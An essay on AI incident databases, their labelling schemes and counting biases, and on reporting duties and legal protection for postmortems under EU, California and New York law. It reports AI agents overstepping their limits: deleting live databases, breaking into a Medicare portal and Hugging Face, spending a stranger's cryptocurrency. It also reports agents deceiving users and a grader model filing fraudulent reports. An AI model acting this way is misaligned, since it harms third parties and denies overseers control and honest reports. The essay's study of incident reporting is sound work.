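The AI Incident Database lets outside groups add their own classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. A scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which is difficult to observe. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, which technology it used and why it failed.

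Neither scheme covers much of the database. In 2024, when it had just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET labels and 188 with labels from the failure scheme, so each covered at most about 29%. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme had been applied to the whole database. The MIT tracker's machine-made labels come close to full coverage, with 1,600 incidents, but they are less informative about causes than they seem.

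One of the MIT schemes records which entity a report presents as the main cause of the risk. For both Replit and PocketOS, that entity is "AI". The labels also mark both events as unintentional, as occurring after deployment, and as a "lack of capability or robustness". These labels are defensible as descriptions of the press coverage. But the scheme allows only one main cause, so it leaves out the shared database at Replit and the broad token at PocketOS. An analyst who counted causes from these labels would find many model failures and hardly any permission problems.

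Even careful readers disagree about the labels. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. To measure their agreement on severity, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which equals 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. It counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one:

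kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The reviewers' agreement score was 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was still 69% of what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on which risk level each incident would have under the EU's AI Act. Four of eight language models scored below zero on that question, which is worse than chance.

After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five schemes. This is encouraging, but they had used the same ten incidents to find the faults in the instructions, so the improvement might not carry over to other incidents. The comparison also favoured the models, because the researchers compared the two human reviewers with each other but compared the models with the answers the reviewers settled on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes. They plan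 a larger study and intend to set aside some incidents to test the final instructions.

### Why a rising count isn't a rising risk

An incident has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry, and each can change from year to year:

entries = tasks × harms per task × share that reach the news × share that editors add.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and that one task in 10,000 does harm. That makes 1,000 harmful events. If 2% reach the news and editors add half of those, the database gains 10 entries. The next year agents carry out 40 million tasks, but only one in 20,000 does harm. Journalists are more interested and cover 3% of the 2,000 harmful events, and a new editor helps the database add three-quarters of those, so it gains 45 entries.

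The count has risen to four and a half times its earlier level, while total harm has doubled and the risk of each task has halved. An official worried about the burden on society would want to know the total harm, and a company deciding whether to use an agent would want to know the risk per task, but neither could work out the change from the 45 entries. A falling count wouldn't be reassuring either if journalists had just lost interest in covering deleted databases.

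The last stage has a surprisingly large effect. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, which is more than the whole group for agents and cybersecurity. Atherton explains that reports about fake election videos led him to look at the local coverage and then work backwards through earlier cases. This was worthwhile because the international press had mostly ignored them, but the count is not evidence either way about whether Kosovo has an unusual problem. Many of the new entries also describe old events, including one dated 2020.

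The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The total therefore mostly reflects deepfakes, and it could rise steeply even while agents became safer. The share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness, the category that contains the Replit and PocketOS incidents, fell between 2021 and 2025, but that could be just because fraud grew faster.

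The OECD also points out that incidents have declined as a proportion of all AI news. This corrects for the growing number of articles about AI, but the proportion still depends on how much other AI news is published. In a given month, many articles about AI companies' stock-market listings would lower it even if agents were no safer.

Calculating an incident rate requires a count of the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's search included this count, finding unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. Companies could do the same for ordinary use by having reviewers check a random sample of agent sessions for harm, then publishing the number of sessions reviewed and the number of problems found. The people who maintain public databases cannot do this from outside the companies.

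### OpenAI's cases

Companies and evaluators have started to publish their own lists of incidents. After the discovery of the posts on the wiki, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what an AI's developers or users intended. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

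OpenAI's list should be more informative than a news database, because OpenAI has the transcripts and can include events that no journalist would have found. But OpenAI decides what to investigate, what counts as misaligned and how much to say. Congressman Pat Ryan wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of other similar cases, and that it refused to answer. OpenAI adopted the framework only after outsiders had published one.

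The incidents may be concentrated in May and June because OpenAI's agents behaved worse in those months, or because OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly given that the break-in came soon after. OpenAI would have to publish which periods and systems it searched, and how many runs it examined, for readers to tell which explanation is right.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR assembled its list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the cases came from:

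| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards, which are safety reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

The list includes only cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on two scales. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a test environment. The deception scale covers the steps it took to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The highest tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

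Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases if the companies had used it. However, a case in which an agent did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported far more severe cases.

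METR selected the incidents informally. It had found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it considered cheating, and kept those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search company documents and included every individual incident with enough detail. This produced 24 incidents, of which 21 came from Anthropic and none from Google or Meta. Because the list depends on what each company published, using it to rank the companies' models would be a mistake and would penalize the company that published most.

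Claude Opus 4.7 placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the cases came from the system card for Opus 4.7, so the model was grading behaviour attributed to itself. METR publishes the grading instructions and the individual scores, so others can repeat the grading with a different model.

METR's criteria are almost the reverse of the AI Incident Database's. An agent that secretly cheats on a test without harming anyone belongs in METR's list but probably not in the database. If an agent misunderstands "clean up" and destroys a survey, the accident doesn't belong in METR's list, though it does belong in the database if the press hears about it. Many of the accidents best suited to blameless postmortems are of this second kind, and neither collection will have them if they stay out of the news.

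However, METR also publishes transcripts for its own 18 cases. A reader can see the agent's instructions and what it wrote before it acted, which is more than either PocketOS entry provides.

### Precedents

The news-based databases are most useful for finding incidents similar to one already known. The Replit deletion, the files that Google's Gemini CLI deleted and the data loss at PocketOS together make a reasonable case for asking model developers to test how their models respond to an unexpected error near live data, whereas any one of these incidents alone could look like bad luck.

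Precedents also make it harder for companies to claim that an incident was unforeseeable. The Replit deletion received wide coverage in July 2025, nine months before the deletion at PocketOS. A company that let agents delete live data in April 2026 could still say that it hadn't expected this particular failure, but it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected a failure of this kind.

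Precedents are harder to find than they should be. An editor linked the Replit entry to the Gemini one, but the PocketOS entry has no such link. Its automatic list of similar incidents omits Replit and includes an unbalanced computer game, a security robot that fell into a fountain and the theft of a large amount of cryptocurrency in 2016. The MIT labels would group the two deletions, but with every other incident classed as an unintentional lack of capability.

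Entries also arrive late. Summer Yue's agent tried to delete her emails in February 2026, but the incident didn't appear in the database until May at the earliest. Someone searching the database on the morning of the PocketOS deletion would have missed the most recent warning.

### What causal learning would require

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that the news-based databases don't record details such as the exact model and its safeguards, so causes are hard to analyse. This is still mostly true. The easiest improvement would be to attach first-hand accounts wherever they exist. The AI Incident Database already accepts responses to an incident, and a reader would learn more about the PocketOS deletion from Railway's post than from a fourth news article.

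The records would also need fields for multiple contributing factors. For an agent, these should cover at least its permissions, its standing instructions, what the harness blocked and whether anybody could undo the action. Each factor should be labelled as known or suspected, with the name of the party that could change it. The failure scheme on the AI Incident Database already uses such labels, but it covers only technical causes and would need to add organisational ones.

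Sidhu and colleagues suggest filing reports in stages under one number. The initial report would contain only what a reporter can reasonably know, such as the system, the setting, the approximate harm and the suspected causes. Later reports would add technical detail and corrections. A later report could then change "permanent data loss" to "recovered after a day" without anybody having to search for the old entry. The first report would also take less work, which matters if the database is to include near misses.

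Better reporting forms wouldn't fill every gap in these databases. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to a database's editors from facts that nobody can recover because the logs never existed or were destroyed. They don't see this as a reason to give up, since investigators in aviation and computer security also work with incomplete evidence. A database that accepted reports only from companies' alert systems would also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

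But companies hold most of the missing facts, and they have no obligation to give them to a public database. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests two options for the United States: a compulsory repository under federal oversight, and a channel through which engineers could send detailed reports with identifying information removed. The second would suit engineers who fear blame. It's less clear how it would work for agents, because other users often most need to know the model, the harness and the host, which together may identify the company.

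## Reporting duties and legal protection

A legislature that wants companies to share what they know about agent accidents can require them to report it or legally protect what they report. The AI laws passed so far mostly require reporting. Aviation and medicine have both reporting requirements and legal protections, because a frank postmortem can become evidence in a lawsuit.

Suppose the surveyors write a good postmortem, which records that the office manager approved forty requests without reading them and that a colleague had warned in March that the agent's permissions were too broad. The homeowner then loses the boundary dispute and sues. In an American civil case, the homeowner's lawyer could normally demand the postmortem before trial and quote it to the jury. American courts usually exclude evidence of a later repair when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, so the firm could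 safely narrow the permissions. But many courts don't extend that rule to the investigation behind the repair, so a cautious lawyer would tell the firm to change the settings and write down as little as possible.

The firm can promise not to punish the manager, but only the law can limit how the homeowner's lawyer uses the manager's account of what happened.

### Reports to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same hill and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the other airline.

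The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
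2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing. It also removes other details that could identify anyone.
4. The anonymous account goes into a public database, and NASA alerts whoever can fix the hazard.

The FAA can still learn of a violation some other way, such as from radar. It may put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal that the person was unfit to fly. The person must also have had no FAA violation in the past five years and must have filed the report within ten days. Limiting the waiver to inadvertent violations roughly matches the distinction a just culture makes between error and recklessness. NASA passes reports about crimes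 and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

Because this scheme excludes accidents, under a direct copy for agents the surveyors' manager could safely report the deletion if a colleague restored the folder on the third day, but not if the survey was permanently lost. The scheme would therefore bring in reports of the near misses that public databases lack, but do little to encourage reports of events like the one at PocketOS. It also protects individuals from a licensing authority, but people who run agents have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer or a customer's lawyer.

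### Accident reports in court

The National Transportation Safety Board handles accidents, and its conclusions are protected differently. Federal law bars anyone from using any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over the accident. Under the board's rules, this bar covers only the report containing its analysis and the probable cause, so claimants can use its investigators' factual reports. Board staff may testify about what they found but may not give their opinions about what it means.

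Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. If the case had gone to trial, the family's lawyers could have told the jury that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but not what the National Transportation Safety Board considered the probable cause. They would have had to hire experts to argue what caused the crash. Because the jury can't hear the board's conclusion, the board can say that a company contributed to a death without deciding who owes damages.

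This bar protects the investigators' opinions much better than it protects the people they interview. The board often publishes its interviews, and a claimant can follow up on factual statements in them, such as an engineer's account of a skipped check. The bar is also worded to cover only civil claims for damages, so it doesn't prevent prosecutors from using a report.

### Protected analysis in hospitals

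The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closest to protecting a postmortem itself. A hospital collects reports and analyses errors in an internal system, then sends the material to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that compares cases from many hospitals and sends back advice. Courts generally can't order the hospital to hand this material over, and claimants can't use it as evidence. In a criminal case, a judge may release it only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

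The protection doesn't cover the patient's chart, bills or other original records, and a hospital can't protect an original by putting a copy in the system. It also can't use the system to avoid other duties. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital had to give a patient's family the incident reports that state law required it to keep.

For an agent accident, the transcript would correspond to the patient's chart, and the discussion of why the integrator chose those permissions would correspond to the protected analysis. An outside body that received analyses from PocketOS, Replit and their competitors could notice that the same model deletes data after an unexpected error, which none of the companies could establish alone. Joining is voluntary. The health department's inspector general found that, after 14 years, 59% of American general hospitals worked with such an organisation.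 Most of those hospitals found it useful, but that is weaker evidence than a fall in errors would be.

### What the AI laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

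California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

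California's law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of catastrophic risk, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the amended version adopts California's.

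| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, an appropriate authority) | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
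| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests | Probably similar to California's |
| Causes | The provider must investigate after reporting | Possible corrective measures | A short description of the event | A short description of the event |
| In effect in December 2026? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

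The first column is mostly empty for now because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before Article 73 was due to apply. The European Commission (2025) had already drafted guidance for that article. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even if Article 73 formally kept its original date, it has almost nothing to apply to until the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

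Only the European rules require much information about causes. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would be useful for agents, since a developer can replace a model overnight. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must provide a "root cause analysis" that covers the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The analysis doesn't have to cover whether someone was short of time or had ignored an earlier warning. California's law doesn't require a company to explain why an incident happened.

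The European Commission wants Article 73 to both detect risks early and ensure accountability. The FAA's first reporting programme ran into trouble because it combined those aims. As Latham & Watkins explain, providers will report to national market surveillance authorities, which can also take action against them. California separates these roles a little. Reports go to its emergency office and only the attorney general can sue for penalties, but the office may pass reports on. None of these laws keeps a company's report out of a lawsuit. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, mainly those whose job is to manage critical safety incidents, but only if the concerns are about very serious dangers.

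### Which agent accidents would count

The PocketOS deletion would not have to be reported in California, because nobody died or was injured, the losses were far below $1 billion, and the model didn't deceive Anthropic. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems wouldn't normally cover a coding agent either. Article 55 could apply if losing a live database counts as serious harm to property, but Railway recovered the data. For similar reasons, the deletions at Replit and in the surveyors' office don't meet the reporting criteria.

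OpenAI's published cases are harder to dismiss, but most of them also seem to fall outside California's reporting requirement. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, while questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. OpenAI labelled the case "critical", but it matches none of California's four categories. In another case, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI used as an automatic grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. That comes closer to deceiving the developer, but California would require a report only if the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

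The break-in at Hugging Face is the most arguable case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test that was designed to measure hacking but not to make them escape. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the law's sense and how much catastrophic risk they demonstrated.

Companies may also report more than they have to, as OpenAI may have done when it sent the European Commission a serious incident report (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Fortune reports OpenAI's argument that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour, which is largely true for the accidents discussed here.

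High thresholds make sense for an emergency office, which doesn't need a report of every deleted folder. But these laws will produce almost no reports of the most common agent accidents, and very few of near misses. California's category for deception is the only one that doesn't require harm.

### Lawyers in the investigation

Companies that have no specific legal protection for their postmortems rely on the protections for legal work. Attorney–client privilege covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the facts themselves, so an engineer who tells the company's lawyer that she saw an alert must still answer truthfully if someone asks her under oath whether she saw it.

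After a security breach, a company often hires a law firm first and lets the law firm hire the technical investigators. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, limit who inside the company can read the findings, and sometimes ask for no final report. As a result, the engineers who have to repair the system may never see the best analysis of why it failed.

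Interviews can't show how many later breaches this caused. The research concerns companies that outsiders had attacked, but a company whose own agent did the damage has at least as much reason to be careful.

After a 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020, a court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, and the bank had shared it with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. A lawyer who has read this decision will advise against following Google's recommendation to circulate postmortems as widely as possible.

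In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says that its outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel", which is the arrangement Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe. OpenAI had good reason to do this, because Hugging Face's complaint to the police was still open when OpenAI made its first public admission, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said, however, that he saw no malicious intent.

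OpenAI published a great deal of technical detail, and the arrangement doesn't prove that it held anything back. But the report leaves out the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue in June, which are the kind of thing a defence lawyer would want to remove. Outsiders can't tell whether legal advice influenced the omission. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods would prefer to protect this sort of analysis directly, so that a company doesn't need to route it through a lawyer.

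### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

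Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
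| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he complained about the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been affected.

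A duty to notify would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Services Australia would have heard by 27 August under a 15-day limit, two weeks sooner than it did, and by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit. Both dates would be earlier if OpenAI knew before 12 August. But none of the laws in the table seems to have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the agent broke through the portal's defences, not OpenAI's. The AI Act applies to companies that place systems or models on the EU market (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026), but this model was internal and the victim was in Australia. Only better monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline can't start to run until someone notices the incident.

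A good reporting duty would also have specified whom to tell. OpenAI wrote to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and its email described a "security vulnerability". A researcher would report a weakness the same way, and staff at first treated the email as that kind of report. A named government contact and a standard heading such as "our system entered yours" might have saved most of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia has no power to make outside companies share information about breaches that involve its customers' identity numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The federal auditor has recommended such a power, but it wouldn't obviously have applied here, since the agent apparently took no identity numbers.

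A protected report would have supplied the explanations missing from the timeline. Someone at OpenAI could have told a neutral body why an agent without the usual safeguards had access to live websites, and what people were doing between 12 August and 10 September. They may have been checking the evidence, waiting for lawyers, or working through a long list of other victims. Staff at Services Australia could have explained why they checked the inbox only once a day. The failed attempt on the health institute was a near miss that would have suited a scheme like NASA's well. However, an anonymous report that takes weeks to process is a poor way to warn an agency about a vulnerability in its portal.

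A public postmortem would have been for other governments that run statistics portals. Once Services Australia had closed the hole, it could have described the agent's task, what the agent did after each refusal and which repairs worked. The documents released in November at a senator's request show who knew what and when, but they don't replace a postmortem, because officials wrote them to manage the crisis rather than explain it. They also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. An agreement between OpenAI and Services Australia to write a postmortem together would have reduced that worry.

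### Who the protection would shield

One objection to protecting any of this is that it helps the company that did the damage against the people it hurt. The objection is stronger for agent accidents than in medicine, because a patient at least knows that something went wrong and in which hospital. Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion until OpenAI wrote to it. Lowenstein Sandler warns that the company's control of the evidence can also affect later proceedings in which one side carries the burden of proof. If the law made everything in a postmortem secret, a company that expected a lawsuit would put all its evidence there to keep it from the other side.

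The usual reply is that the law can protect only the analysis and leave the facts open to claimants. The transport board's rules and the patient-safety law both do this. For an agent accident, the facts open to claimants would include the transcript, the logs, the permissions, the model version and when people learned of the problem. The protected analysis would include opinions about why the accident happened, the reviewers' ranking of contributing factors, and suggested repairs. The homeowner could then prove that the agent deleted the folder after the manager clicked "approve", but could not quote the firm's own verdict on the agent's permissions.

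Hugging Face got nearly the reverse from OpenAI. Its chief executive asked for the raw records of what the agents did, but OpenAI offered a technical report, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. The report was useful, but OpenAI had selected and interpreted its contents. With the raw records, Hugging Face could have reached its own conclusions, though some details, such as working passwords, would have needed redacting.

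This division is less clear in practice. "I saw the alert and assumed it was part of the test" is a fact, but an engineer will say it only if it's safe to do so. Hospital law handles this by protecting what a nurse tells the safety team while still letting the claimant question the nurse under oath. Re-runs of a model are harder to classify. A developer that repeats the accident a thousand times has produced an analysis, but a claimant who can't run the model has no other way to get the result. An exception like the one for criminal cases in the patient-safety law would help. It would let a judge release results that matter to the claim and aren't available elsewhere.

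Protection could also depend on telling the victim promptly. Pilots lose the protection of NASA's reporting program if they file after ten days. Under the same limit, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by 22 August to keep its analysis of the Medicare breach out of court.
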